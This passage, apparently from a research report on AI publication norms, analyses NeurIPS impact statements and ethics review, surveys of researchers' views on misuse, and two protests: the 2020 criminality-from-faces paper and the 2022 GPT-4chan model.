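Much of the paper's discussion of harm is research, with its own tests and results. Some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on these questions, and the list of contributions credits people for analyzing threats, fairness and ethical impact. Few university groups could spare that many people. The frank discussion of harm did not stop the paper from winning one of the conference's best paper awards.

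The statement describes dangers, but researchers did not have to write one to release their work. OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private, but NeurIPS had not asked it to and would have accepted the same statement if OpenAI had put them online. The shortest statements in the collection, which say only "Not applicable", also met the requirement.

### The checklist and later rules

In 2021, new program chairs replaced the separate statement with a checklist. They had looked at a survey of authors and at discussions from a workshop at the 2020 meeting, and concluded that authors wanted "more guidance" on responsible research and "more flexibility" in how they discussed it (quoted by Ashurst and colleagues). Hecht and the conference's ethics adviser, Iason Gabriel, had joined a panel on ethical oversight at the workshop, according to its programme (AI Broader Impacts Workshop, 2020).

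The checklist included the question "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" along with items on reproducibility and other good practices. Authors could put the discussion anywhere in the paper. NeurIPS asked only about negative effects, which made it harder to satisfy the requirement with a paragraph praising the work. A discussion beside the relevant result may also be more useful than one at the end.

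But the discussion now counted towards the page limit. NeurIPS gave authors an extra page, which they could fill with anything, so a paragraph about harm took up space they could have used for another experiment. The change also made it harder for outsiders to see whether authors were taking the requirement seriously, because they could no longer collect the statements from a labelled section.

Ashurst and colleagues concluded that the 2020 rule gave authors little incentive to do more than the minimum. Prunkl and colleagues suggested awarding prizes for good statements, citing them, and involving outside experts in peer review, which would have rewarded effort or made poor work easier to notice. The checklist later provided more guidance but did not solve the incentive problem.

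ICML later introduced its own impact statement, and by 2024 it required one in every paper. Authors who saw nothing to highlight could use a standard sentence, provided by ICML, to state that their paper aims to advance machine learning and that none of its many possible consequences needs special mention. In 2020, a respondent to Abuhamad and Rheault's survey had predicted that the NeurIPS statements would become "pro forma" as authors copied earlier ones.

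NeurIPS has since put more emphasis on conduct. NeurIPS (2023) published a code of ethics and revised its guidelines for reviewers to match. The code covers harm done during research, such as using people's data without consent, and harm from later uses, such as surveillance. It also lists ways to reduce harm, including documenting data and controlling access to risky models. In its 2026 handbook, NeurIPS likewise asks authors to put safeguards on models with a high risk of misuse. This is closer to a publication restriction than anything in the 2020 statement because it concerns what authors release, but it applies to the model and they can still publish the paper.

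### Finding the papers that need review

Ethics review grew quickly after its first year. In 2021, NeurIPS recruited 105 ethics reviewers and sent them flagged papers regardless of technical quality. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji et al., 2021) describes the reviews as "educational, not prohibitive". Technical reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions (2.9%) that year. The number flagged rose to 474 (4.4%) in 2022 and 502 (3.8%) in 2023.

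Only some of these papers raised the kind of concern that might justify withholding research. In 2021, technical reviewers cited harmful applications or effects in 52 papers, privacy and security in 51, and research integrity problems, such as plagiarism, in 47. Some reviewers flagged papers for presenting their results badly, which is not a reason for an ethics review.

A NeurIPS experiment on peer review made it possible to measure how consistently reviewers flagged papers. The conference sent 882 submissions to two independent committees each. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, with only three papers in common. Random flagging would have produced an expected overlap of about 0.6 papers (23 × 22/882), so the committees did better than chance. Still, a paper flagged by one committee had only about a 13% chance of being flagged by the other.

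Mistaken flags lower that figure, and two committees might agree more often about a truly dangerous paper. But Bengio and colleagues also found that reviewers had missed serious cases. When the chairs searched the submissions for certain keywords late in the process, they found unflagged papers on surveillance and on generating faces or voices, as well as papers using datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. Bengio and colleagues recommended making such searches routine, which would reduce reliance on technical reviewers who may never have thought about misuse.

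The ethics reviewers also often disagreed. Of the papers that two of them examined, both found no ethical issue in about 35%, both found one in 39%, and they split on the other 26%. Their agreement of about 74% is moderate, since two people choosing at random but finding issues at the same overall rate would have agreed on about half. That may be enough for advising authors, but it would be uncomfortable to let a single reviewer's opinion block a paper.

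This evidence partly supports the researcher who complained about the 2020 rejections, because it suggests that the outcome for some authors would depend on who reviewed their paper. It doesn't show ideological bias, since reviewers can also disagree because the guidance is vague or because one of them read the paper more carefully. In 2021, NeurIPS limited the risk of inconsistent outcomes by leaving serious cases to the program chairs and ethics review chairs.

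### How often ethics review stops a paper

A broader impact statement does not itself restrict anything, and ethics reviewers have rarely done more than ask for changes. In many of the 2021 cases where they found a problem, they only recommended that the authors think about it and discuss it in the paper. They sometimes asked for more experiments or a different dataset, or recommended limits on distributing data or code. Bengio and colleagues do not say how many authors followed the advice to limit distribution, which would be the clearest sign that ethics review restricts what researchers release.

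NeurIPS conditionally accepted eight papers that year and eventually accepted all of them. It rejected one main-conference paper on ethical grounds because its authors could not have made the necessary changes before the final deadline. With more time, they might have fixed the problem and published. NeurIPS also rejected a paper on datasets, partly for ethical reasons.

The pattern was similar at NAACL, a conference on language processing. *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021) reports seven conditional acceptances. Most of the conditions required authors to explain how they had handled research on human subjects, including any approval from a review board. Such requests protect the people in a study and give readers more information about it, but they have little to do with preventing the publication of dangerous methods.

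Ethics review may affect research even though it leads to few rejections. Some authors may avoid risky projects or remove a dataset before submitting because they expect questions, and nobody counts those decisions. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) describes the aim as improving awareness and practice, which rejection rates cannot measure. A survey asking authors what they had changed or withheld, and why, would be more informative.

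NeurIPS permits preprints, so authors can also make their work public before review. In 2020, sixteen weeks passed between the paper deadline and the decisions. OpenAI posted the GPT-3 paper on 28 May, eight days before that deadline, so anyone could read about the method before a NeurIPS reviewer had seen the statement on its dangers.

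## Later surveys on misuse of research

Since 2019, researchers have surveyed people in AI several more times, asking more about misuse than about publication. Three of these surveys covered people in natural language processing (NLP). In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked about controversies in the field, including ethical ones. In *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee and colleagues asked specifically about dual use. The board of the Association for Computational Linguistics later asked the association's special interest groups to report on dual use. After that request, Van Miltenburg (2025) surveyed people who work on systems that write text, in *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation*.

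Two other surveys covered AI more broadly. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London (UCL) survey of people who had posted AI papers on arXiv. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compares AI practitioners with the public.

| Survey | When | Who could take part | Answers analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thorny Roses* | April–June 2022 | Anyone working in NLP | 48 |
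| Michael and colleagues | May–June 2022 | Anyone doing NLP research; the results cover only authors of at least two recent ACL papers | 327 of the 480 who finished, about 5% of all such authors |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | Authors of AI papers on arXiv | 4,260, about 4% of those invited |
| Van Miltenburg | October 2024 | A mailing list of 400–500 people | 23, about 5% of the list |
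| Loakman and Lin | 2025 | AI academics and industry professionals; the public | 76 practitioners, 212 members of the public |

None of these samples represents AI researchers well. Michael and colleagues recruited heavily through Twitter, and 58% of their respondents were in the United States, compared with 35% of ACL members. Of the 256 people who started the survey for *Thorny Roses*, 48 finished it, and most of the others stopped after giving details about themselves. Those who continued to the dual-use questions were probably more interested in the subject than those who left.

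The UCL survey is much larger, which reduces chance error but doesn't correct for bias in who chose to reply. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The answers they analysed came from 4.3% of the 99,516 people invited. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends the methods of a competing survey, gives the rate as 4% and says the UCL team apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. The UCL team kept only completed questionnaires from people who clicked "yes" on a consent form, which may explain the difference.

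### Responsibility for systems that are easy to misuse

Michael and colleagues asked whether it is unethical to build and publicly release a system that people could easily use to do harm. Of the respondents who took a side, 59% agreed. The margin of sampling error is 5 or 6 points either way, so the majority is fairly secure among people like those who replied.

The 59% agreement found by Michael and colleagues matches the share who supported pre-publication review in 2019 only by coincidence. Michael and colleagues left out people who gave no opinion, and doing the same for the 2019 survey raises its figure to 64%. Their sample also had a higher proportion of women, who agreed much more often than men (74% compared with 53%). If 91% of the respondents had been men, as in 2019, agreement would have been about 55%.

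The statement is about releasing a system, so a researcher could agree with it and still publish a full description of how to build one. Others who agreed may have thought that nobody should build such a system, or that its developer should use managed access instead of public release. "Easily" is also open to interpretation. One person might think a language model that can write phishing emails is easy to misuse, while another might think it no worse than a word processor. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the wording is vague. They wanted a general sense of how responsible researchers feel for what others do with their systems.

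In the UCL survey two years later, two thirds of respondents agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world effects. This claim is broader because it covers accidents as well as misuse. Respondents may also have been thinking of large companies rather than their own research groups.

Many researchers who accept responsibility do not want outside control. Only 41% of the NLP respondents thought governments should regulate the development and deployment of NLP systems. Even if all of them also thought it unethical to release easily misused systems, roughly 18% of respondents held that view but opposed regulation. Some may have preferred the field to set its own rules, but the survey didn't cover that.

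People who agreed that such releases are unethical also tended to be concerned about artificial general intelligence and to believe that the field is moving towards it. This resembles the 2019 finding that support for review rose with the priority people gave to AI safety. This pattern was also weak, accounting for only 5.5% of the variation in people's answers and backgrounds.

### What respondents thought their colleagues believed

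Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to predict how many people in the field would agree with each statement, an idea they took from surveys of philosophers. They wanted to find false beliefs about other researchers' views, because such beliefs can affect what people do. A junior researcher might avoid an important topic after wrongly concluding that nobody else values it. Similarly, a researcher who wrongly thought that colleagues didn't care about misuse might keep quiet about a risky release.

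Respondents made each prediction by choosing one of five ranges, from 0–20% to 80–100%, and Michael and colleagues averaged the midpoints of the chosen ranges. Even correct predictions could therefore average to something other than the true figure. For misusable systems, the true figure was 59%, but correct predictions would have averaged 50%, the midpoint of the 40–60% range. The last column of the table gives this benchmark for each statement.

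| Statement | Agreed | Average prediction | Average if everyone had chosen the right range |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLP research has had a positive effect on the world | 89% | Below 74% | 90% |
| NLP research will have a positive effect in future | 87% | Below 72% | 90% |
| Ethics can conflict with the progress of science | 74% | 59% | 70% |
| It is unethical to build and release easily misused systems | 59% | 57% | 50% |
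| Governments should regulate NLP | 41% | Close to 41% | 50% |
| Better data and accuracy could solve the main ethical problems | 25% | 47% | 30% |

Respondents overestimated their colleagues' pessimism about the field. They also greatly overestimated how many would say that better data and more accurate models could solve the main ethical problems. Misuse is one reason to doubt that solution, since a more accurate model can be more useful to a criminal. The 2020 NeurIPS statements covered bias and unreliability more than misuse, but if the researchers who wrote them shared these NLP researchers' views, most did not think bias and unreliability were the only problems.

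The average prediction about easily misused systems was 57%, only two points too low, but this doesn't mean that most respondents predicted well. To produce that average, at least roughly one in six must have chosen a range above 60%. On regulation, 31% of respondents predicted that no more than a fifth of the field would agree, even though the average prediction was accurate. People who are unsure tend to guess near the middle, as Michael and colleagues note, and this produces a good average whenever the field is close to evenly split. Respondents who were completely confident in their predictions were off by 21 points on average, slightly more than any other group.

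These predictions are weak evidence that researchers know one another's views on misuse. But they suggest that researchers as a group did not hold a strong, mistaken belief that their colleagues were indifferent to it, so such a belief probably isn't the main reason for any lack of action.

### How much misuse worries researchers

In the UCL survey, O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI, and sorted 3,718 answers into categories by hand. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, was the main worry for 3.4%.

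The team used "malicious use" for deliberate harm and "misuse" for incorrect or inappropriate use, but the distinction is unclear. For example, they gave an answer about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands" as an example of misuse, though it sounds like malicious use. An answer could belong to more than one category, so the share of answers that mentioned at least one of the two is between 10.6% and 20.5%.

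These percentages understate how many researchers worry about misuse, because each person named only their main worry. Respondents also chose from a list of ways AI could harm people's lives, most often picking disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. At least two of these usually involve deliberate harm.

Concern was much higher when Kaffee and colleagues asked NLP researchers about their own work. Of the 48 respondents, 77% said the potential misuse of their research was somewhat or very important to them, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. But only 46% said they thought about it often or always.

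Surveys also differ in what they mean by dual use. Kaffee and colleagues settled on a definition that covers only malicious reuse of work that its creators meant no harm by. Van Miltenburg used a broader one that includes any unintended consequence that hurts people. The language-generation specialists accordingly named a wide range of harms, without counts for each:

- manipulation, fake news, impersonation and fraud;
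- loss of creative jobs and of contact between people;
- cheating by students and researchers, and a flood of generated text online;
- too much trust in faulty output, including in medicine;
- energy and water use, and neglect of minority languages.

Withholding a model could hinder a fraudster, but it wouldn't help people whose language existing models don't support. Worry about harm that includes both problems is therefore poor evidence of support for publication restrictions. Two of the 23 respondents saw no point in asking about the harms of language generation in particular, and one compared the question to asking about the dangers of matches, a hammer or a kitchen sink.

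Estimates of general concern about AI vary even more. In Loakman and Lin's survey, 46% of practitioners thought AI's present effect on society was negative. In the UCL survey, 9% of researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. The questions differed, and Loakman and Lin recruited people through university mailing lists, social media and industry contacts. Given such a large gap, neither figure is a reliable estimate for the whole field.

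### Precautions that researchers take

Kaffee and colleagues asked respondents to describe in their own words what they did to limit the misuse of their research. The most common answer, given by 31.8%, was that they did nothing. Another 22.7% chose tasks they believed were less open to misuse. These shares are consistent with 14 and 10 out of 44 answers, so a few people could change them noticeably. The answers probably overstate how much NLP researchers in general do to limit misuse, because most people left the survey before they reached this question.

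Some respondents described risks in their papers, built datasets carefully, or turned down certain sources of funding. Others limited access to their code or data, which is a publication restriction. Their answers are the only direct evidence from these surveys that researchers restrict their own work because of possible misuse. Limiting access was less common than choosing a safer task, and fewer than 23% of the answers mentioned it. Kaffee and colleagues note that limiting access can also keep out people with legitimate uses.

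Doing nothing to prevent misuse may be reasonable for some kinds of research. Respondents rated how vulnerable their tasks were to misuse on a scale from 1 to 5, and the averages ranged from 4.3 for NLP applications to 2.7 for information retrieval, which includes search engines. Someone who improves a search method may have nothing worth withholding. The number of withheld papers is also an incomplete measure of caution, because it leaves out researchers who avoided a dangerous project from the start and never had to decide whether to publish.

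Respondents mostly considered misuse when they were developing ideas or writing papers, and less often after submission. Writing is a good time for pre-publication review because authors can still leave something out. Kaffee and colleagues would like more attention to the later stages, since possible harms are often clearer once a system exists.

In Kaffee and colleagues' survey, only 37.5% of respondents felt supported by their institutions in preventing misuse. Most had access to an ethics board, but these boards mainly protect the people in a study, so a researcher with access to one may still have nobody to ask about misuse. Kaffee and colleagues asked how to improve their draft definition of dual use, which most respondents found too vague, but they did not ask what help people wanted.

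Kaffee and colleagues responded with an eight-question checklist for authors. Five questions are about how people might use the work, for example for surveillance or military purposes. The other three cover what the authors and their institution have done about misuse, including whether an ethics board reviewed the work for dual use and approved it. Such a review would be a stronger check than the discussion among authors in the 2019 survey, but a researcher could answer "no" to that question and still publish.

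Van Miltenburg's respondents suggested precautions such as training for users and researchers, labels or hidden watermarks on generated text, and safeguards that make models refuse harmful requests. Some wanted ethics boards to assess research proposals, which would catch problems earlier than pre-publication review. But people in industry may not have an ethics board, so a conference that required approval could exclude them. None of the suggestions was to keep a paper or model private, and one was to "open source as much as possible" so that others could examine the work critically.

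Involving the public in these decisions may be less popular. According to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the UCL survey, researchers wanted the public involved "downstream, not upstream", which presumably means in decisions about how people use AI rather than about the research itself. They could still favour review by outside experts.

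Model cards, the documents that developers publish with their models, offer another way to compare concern with conduct. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compared the risks listed in model cards with a collection of risks drawn from research and the harms recorded in a database of AI incidents. Malicious use made up over 22% of the recorded harms and 17% of the risks drawn from research, but only 4% of those in model cards. Part of the gap may exist because developers who think a model is too dangerous to release have no reason to publish a card for it. Even so, developers who did release their models rarely warned about deliberate misuse.

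### Limits on topics, models and papers

Van Miltenburg asked whether any topics that seemed to belong to language generation were "ethically or legally out of bounds". Seven of the 23 respondents said yes, naming military applications, malicious content, manipulative text, impersonation, encouraging emotional attachment to AI companions, and imitating the style of authors whose work is under copyright. Because the question combined ethics and law, some respondents may have meant only that a topic was illegal. Van Miltenburg adds that there can be good reasons to study all of these topics. For example, a researcher might generate manipulative text to learn how to detect it.

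The NLP researchers were more divided when Michael and colleagues asked whether it is inherently unethical to develop systems that predict people's emotions, gender identity or sexual orientation; 48% agreed. Kosinski and Wang's study of faces would fall under this description. Several respondents objected that the question grouped passing emotions with lasting traits, so the near-even split may partly reflect different readings. Ruling out a topic also goes further than restricting publication, because it prevents the research itself.

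In the same survey, 63% of respondents agreed that anonymous reviewing is valuable enough to justify limits on circulating papers under review. Respondents had predicted that only 51% would agree, perhaps because opponents had been louder online. These limits are temporary, apply to everyone, and don't require anyone to decide whether a particular paper is dangerous. The result suggests that many NLP researchers would accept a delay for a good enough reason, but it doesn't show that they consider preventing misuse such a reason.

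Most respondents to the UCL survey agreed that advanced AI models should be open-source. O'Donovan and colleagues did not define "open-source", which some people use for any model with downloadable weights and others only for models released with their code and data. Two thirds of respondents also wanted creators held responsible for the effects of their systems, so at least about one in six agreed with both statements. They may have thought that openness makes it easier to hold developers to account. A majority also thought the technology industry had too much say over research priorities, and open models would give researchers outside the large companies more to work with.

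Researchers could test support for publication restrictions more directly by describing a specific case, such as a model that writes unusually convincing phishing messages. They could ask separately whether its creators should publish the paper, the code and the weights, and how long they should withhold anything. None of the five surveys reports a question like this. In the table, "concern" means worry about harm, "duty" means a belief that creators are responsible for that harm, "review" means checks or discussion before publication, and "restriction" means limits on what researchers release.

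| Survey | Concern | Duty | Review | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Only to protect anonymous reviewing |
| *Thorny Roses* | Yes | No | Partly: when researchers consider misuse and what support they use | Only where respondents named it as a precaution |
| Van Miltenburg | Yes | No | Only where respondents suggested it | Limits on topics, not on publication |
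| O'Donovan and colleagues | Yes | Yes | None reported | Indirectly, through support for open-source models |
| Loakman and Lin | Yes | None reported | None reported | None reported |

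## Protests against particular papers and models

The surveys asked about misuse in general, but researchers have also signed open letters about particular cases. In June 2020, more than a thousand people urged a publisher not to publish a paper on predicting criminality from faces. Two years later, several hundred condemned a developer who had trained a language model on abusive forum posts and used it to post on the same forum. A public signature shows a little more commitment than an anonymous survey answer, though opposing someone else's work is easier than holding back one's own.

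### The paper on faces and criminality

In early May 2020, Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania announced software that it said could tell from a picture of someone's face whether they were a criminal, with 80% accuracy and no racial bias. The university wanted the software to help police prevent crime. It withdrew the announcement after harsh criticism, and one of the researchers promised a new one that would address the concerns. According to VentureBeat's *Letter decrying predictive criminality AI research paper passes 1000 signatures*, the new announcement was identical to the first. In it, the university said that Springer, a large scientific publisher, would publish the paper in a book series.

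The Intercept's *Troubling study says artificial intelligence can predict who will be criminals* (2016) describes an earlier study by two researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who used photographs of 1,856 people. They claimed that criminals' faces differed from other people's in the curve of the lip, the distance between the inner corners of the eyes, and an angle between the nose and mouth.

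The Coalition for Critical Technology, a group of academics that grew out of writing the letter, released it on 23 June. The Coalition's *Who We Are* says that more than twenty scholars worked on the early drafts. According to Vice's *Over 1000 AI experts condemn racist algorithms that claim to predict crime*, the group demanded that Springer withdraw the paper, condemn the use of such methods, and commit to not publishing similar studies in future.

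More than 1,000 people had signed the letter by the time of the first press reports. The BBC's *Facial recognition to 'predict criminals' sparks row over AI bias* gives 1,700, and *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), a thesis on the pitfalls of AI, gives more than 2,000. The signatories included machine learning researchers, sociologists, historians and ethicists, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Race science?* (2020), and some worked at Harvard, MIT, Google and Microsoft. None of these accounts breaks the total down by field, so the letter is poor evidence of how many machine learning researchers wanted to stop the paper.

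### Why the signatories thought the science was unsound

Training a system like this requires photographs of people labelled as criminals or not, and the labels usually come from arrest or court records. The letter argued that these records reflect whom the police choose to arrest, how judges rule, and who gets a lenient sentence. A program that matched the labels perfectly would therefore predict who gets arrested or convicted, and would reproduce any racial bias in those decisions. Researchers could check whether it had the same error rate for each racial group, but a claim of "no racial bias" based on that test would mean little, because they would be counting errors against the same records.

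Audrey Beard, one of the letter's organizers, told Vice that any system for predicting criminality would be racially biased. The signatories did not need a claim this strong, because Harrisburg's main claim already fails if nobody can use records like these to show that such a system is unbiased.

*The “Criminality From Face” Illusion* (2020), a journal article that came out six months later, makes a related argument about experimental design. It concludes that attempts to detect criminality from faces are bound to fail, and that the successes in recent papers are illusions produced by inadequate experiments. For example, if a study took its photographs of criminals from police files and the rest from the web, a program could score well by recognising the type of photograph.

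The signatories also worried about how people would use the result. If 1% of 10,000 people were criminals and the software classified 80% of both criminals and non-criminals correctly, it would flag 80 criminals and 1,980 other people, so 96% of those flagged would be innocent. The signatories thought that publication by a major company would help legitimise and spread "repeatedly debunked, socially harmful research", as quoted in Legal IT Insider's *Heavyweight AI research group says using biometric data to predict criminality*.

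### What stopped the paper

Springer announced on Twitter on 23 June, the day the letter came out, that it would not publish the paper. Two days later, it told VentureBeat that it had never accepted the paper. The authors had submitted it to a conference whose proceedings Springer was going to publish. After peer review, the editor of the book series decided on 16 June to reject it, and told the authors on 22 June.

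If these dates are right, peer review stopped the paper a week before the letter's release. The letter may have circulated earlier, though, and the editor could have known about the criticism in May. Springer keeps its reviews confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether the reviewers objected to the methods, the ethics or the bad publicity. The paper most likely failed peer review, possibly partly because of the earlier criticism.

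The researchers who wrote the letter wanted to do more than stop one paper. Chelsea Barabas, one of them, said in MIT Technology Review's *AI researchers say scientific publishers help perpetuate racist algorithms* (2020) that "race science" kept returning because publishers published it. The letter achieved little toward that wider aim. According to *Automating Ambiguity*, neither the editors nor the publisher issued a statement condemning such work, and over about nine months Springer published 531 papers with "emotion detection" in the title and 151 with "crime detection".

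Those counts show that Springer kept publishing in neighbouring areas, but not that it published more papers like Harrisburg's. A paper on crime detection might be about spotting a burglary on video, not reading character from faces. The third demand raises the same difficulty, because a publisher that promised to refuse "similar" studies would have to decide which studies were similar.

### A survey of facial-recognition researchers

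Also in 2020, the journal Nature surveyed 480 researchers in facial recognition, computer vision and AI, two thirds of them from Europe and North America. Biometric Update's summary of the results, *Ban public real-time face biometrics, 4 in 10 researchers say*, does not give a response rate, and respondents may have been more interested in ethics than their colleagues.

| Topic | Answers |
|---|---|
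| Research on vulnerable groups | About 25% found it acceptable with consent; 71% said it was or might be unethical |
| Photographs of people in datasets | 40% (193 of 480) wanted specific informed consent |
| Research on traits such as sexual identity or ethnicity | About 15% said nobody should do it; over 40% wanted informed consent |
| Approval by an ethics board | Just under half thought studies should need it; about a quarter said it depended on the research |
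| Ways to prevent unethical studies | A slight majority favoured ethical checks in peer review; over 40% favoured more diligence and retractions by journals |

Most of these answers are about protecting the people in the photographs. A researcher could satisfy nearly all of them by asking permission and getting a board's approval, and could still publish everything. Support for retractions is closer than most of the other survey results to support for restricting publication, but it applies to studies that broke ethical rules, and Biometric Update reports it together with support for greater diligence.

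Only about 15% of these respondents, who work on faces, wanted to rule out research on sensitive traits altogether. In the 2022 survey of language researchers, nearly half objected to developing systems that predict such traits. The questions differed, but the groups' fields may also help explain the gap, since people may be slower to condemn research that they or their colleagues do.

Far more respondents wanted to require approval from ethics boards than thought the boards could review the research competently. More than half wanted more training in the ethics of facial recognition, and only about a quarter of those had received any. ID Tech Wire's *Academic community split over ethics* notes the lack of consensus in the results. The letter's signatories were therefore not speaking for a united field, although the survey did not ask about predicting criminality.

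### GPT-4chan

On 3 June 2022, Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released a video about a language model he called GPT-4chan. He had fine-tuned GPT-J, a freely available model, on 134.5 million posts from a section of the anonymous message board 4chan known for racism, sexism and conspiracy theories. Mellor (2022), in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*, reports that ten bots running the model made 30,000 posts over two 24-hour periods, about a tenth of all posts in that section. Many users took the bots for people.

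Kilcher put the model's weights on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and released code for running the model on a server, but kept the code for his bots private. He warned in the documentation that the model was very likely to produce racist and otherwise hateful text. He also strongly advised against using it in the real world without understanding its behaviour and setting strict limits, which is hard to reconcile with his own bots.

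Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, accused Kilcher of using the bots to experiment on people without their knowledge or consent. She pointed out that many of the forum's users were underage or belonged to the groups the posts attacked, and said no ethics board would have approved the experiment. She and others also criticised the release of the model's weights, because it let anyone use the model to harass people elsewhere.

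Kilcher called the project a prank and said the forum's users expected bots and vile language. He twice asked Oakden-Rayner for a concrete example of harm, or even a likely harm that people could not cause with GPT-2 or GPT-J. He also argued the model did not make abuse much easier, since he hadn't released the bots and most websites block automated posting. His supporters said such models were acceptable for academic purposes and would raise awareness of the problem.

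In an essay for The Gradient (2022), Andrey Kurenkov, a doctoral student at Stanford, compared the request for proof of harm to releasing a toolkit for spreading malware and declaring it harmless a few days later. The reply is fair because abuse takes time to appear and victims may never learn which model wrote a message. Kilcher's comparison with GPT-J is a stronger argument, since the training posts were also public and a skilled person could have used them to build the same model. The release mainly helped people who could program but knew little about machine learning, the middle group that Shevlane and Dafoe say gains most from publication.

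The model's scientific value was modest. Kilcher reported that it did better than GPT-3 and GPT-J on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. But on the multiple-choice version, all three scored worse than random guessing. Kurenkov suggested that GPT-4chan had lost some misconceptions and was answering more randomly, and that training GPT-J on random text would have raised its score even more. The result was better evidence of a weakness in the test than of the model's honesty. The model could still have helped researchers study hate speech, but Kilcher could have emailed it to those who asked, as he offered to do with the records of the bots' conversations.

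### Hugging Face's decision

According to *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023), Hugging Face had no content policy that covered the case. Its 2021 terms of service let it remove anything it had "a concern about", but did not specify which kinds of models it would refuse. Three days after the upload, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote that he did not support the experiment. At first he was willing to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and turned off the features that let visitors try or deploy it with a click.

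The company's engineers then quickly released a tool for limiting who could download a model, and the tool was in use by 7 June. Soon afterwards, Hugging Face blocked access completely. People had already downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and several of them posted copies elsewhere.

Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face before the release. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face employee, later said that the tool for limiting access was not ready and that the company probably should have asked Kilcher to wait. A short delay would have let Hugging Face offer managed access from the start. The case shows how pre-publication review could help, since a conversation before the upload might have achieved more than blocking access after 1,400 downloads. The Gradient reports that Kilcher's group discussed the technical details at length in its public text chat but did not discuss the possible harms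 there, though members may have done so elsewhere.

Hugging Face wrote a fuller policy that August, but it gave no standards for judging models and only invited public discussion of them. In June 2023, the company published a list of restricted content that also applied to models and included content promoting discrimination or hate speech. Gorwa and Veale point out that a host can judge a model by what its developer intended, how people have used it, or what it could do. Intent is the easiest to assess because developers usually describe it. But Kilcher denied having designed GPT-4chan to produce harmful content, so a rule based only on stated intent might have allowed the model to stay.

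### The statement against Kilcher

On 21 June, Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang and Stanford political scientist Rob Reich circulated a statement condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan. By 5 July, 360 people had signed it. They included university professors and employees of DeepMind, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank*. This protest therefore came more from within AI than the 2020 letter did.

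The signatories objected that Kilcher had posted thousands of hateful messages without saying a bot had written them. They accepted that somebody might reasonably train a language model on toxic speech, for example to detect it. Hugging Face had already blocked the model, and the signatories did not ask it to do anything more. A researcher could therefore sign the statement while believing that Kilcher was entitled to share the weights.

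### What the two protests opposed

| | Paper on faces, 2020 | GPT-4chan, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Main objection | The science was invalid and would support racist policing | The developer had acted recklessly |
| What signatories wanted | Springer to drop the paper, condemn the methods and refuse similar studies | Public condemnation of the developer's conduct |
| Who restricted the work | The editor of a book series | Hugging Face |
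| When | A week before the letter's release | More than a week before the statement |
| Signatures | More than 2,000 | 360 after two weeks |

The 2020 signatories thought the paper's central claim was false, which is a common reason for journals to reject papers. The 2022 signatories objected to what Kilcher did with a model, and someone who agreed with them could still oppose limits on papers about how to build one. Neither protest was mainly about whether a sound result was too dangerous to publish. Kosinski and Wang's study of sexual orientation comes closer to raising that question, because they presented their finding as both accurate and threatening.

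The demand that Springer refuse similar studies goes further than ordinary peer review because it would exclude papers before anyone had read them. Signatories who believed that no such study could be valid might see this as a rule about quality, like a physics journal's refusal to consider designs for perpetual-motion machines. The rule would restrict hazardous knowledge only if a publisher applied it to research that might be correct.

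### Whether petitions replace review with pressure

The main complaint about such petitions is that they only count supporters, whereas reviewers read a paper and explain their judgement. The count also leaves out people who read the petition and declined to sign. Most signatories in 2020 presumably had not read the paper, since it was unpublished, and knew about it from a press release. Editors might also reject a sound but unpopular study to avoid a public campaign. Anil Jain, a prominent biometrics researcher, warned in connection with Nature's survey that bad actions should not be allowed to "curtail scientific exchange", according to Biometric Update.

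Petitions can also be unfair to individuals, who can't ignore a few hundred signatures as easily as a large company can. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* describes the condemnation of a single independent researcher as "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour". Critics of a project face pressure too. After her exchange with Kilcher, Oakden-Rayner received transphobic and other hateful messages, which Kilcher condemned.

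The organizers can reply that neither petition replaced a review. Springer's editor had already made a decision in 2020, and the signatories' argument about arrest records applied to any paper making such a claim, whatever its details. Kilcher had released his model through YouTube and Hugging Face, and no conference or ethics board had examined it. Where no review exists, public criticism may be the only check. Hugging Face limited access to the model after critics complained on Twitter and on its own site.

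This answers the charge that the two petitions overrode a proper process, but petitions are still a poor way to decide what researchers may publish. They are slow (both of these arrived after the decision), and they reach only the few projects that attract attention. They are more useful for asking an institution to adopt a rule, because it can then apply the rule to everyone and explain its decisions. Springer could have answered the 2020 letter by stating what evidence it would require from any study that claims to infer character from faces. That would have addressed the scientific objection without banning the subject.

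## Restricted papers and data in AI for biology

Some researchers who apply AI to chemistry and biology have withheld parts of their own papers and asked outside experts to check the rest, whereas the people who signed the protests of 2020 and 2022 objected to other people's work. These researchers' results could help someone make a poison or a virus, and their fields already had rules about dangerous research.

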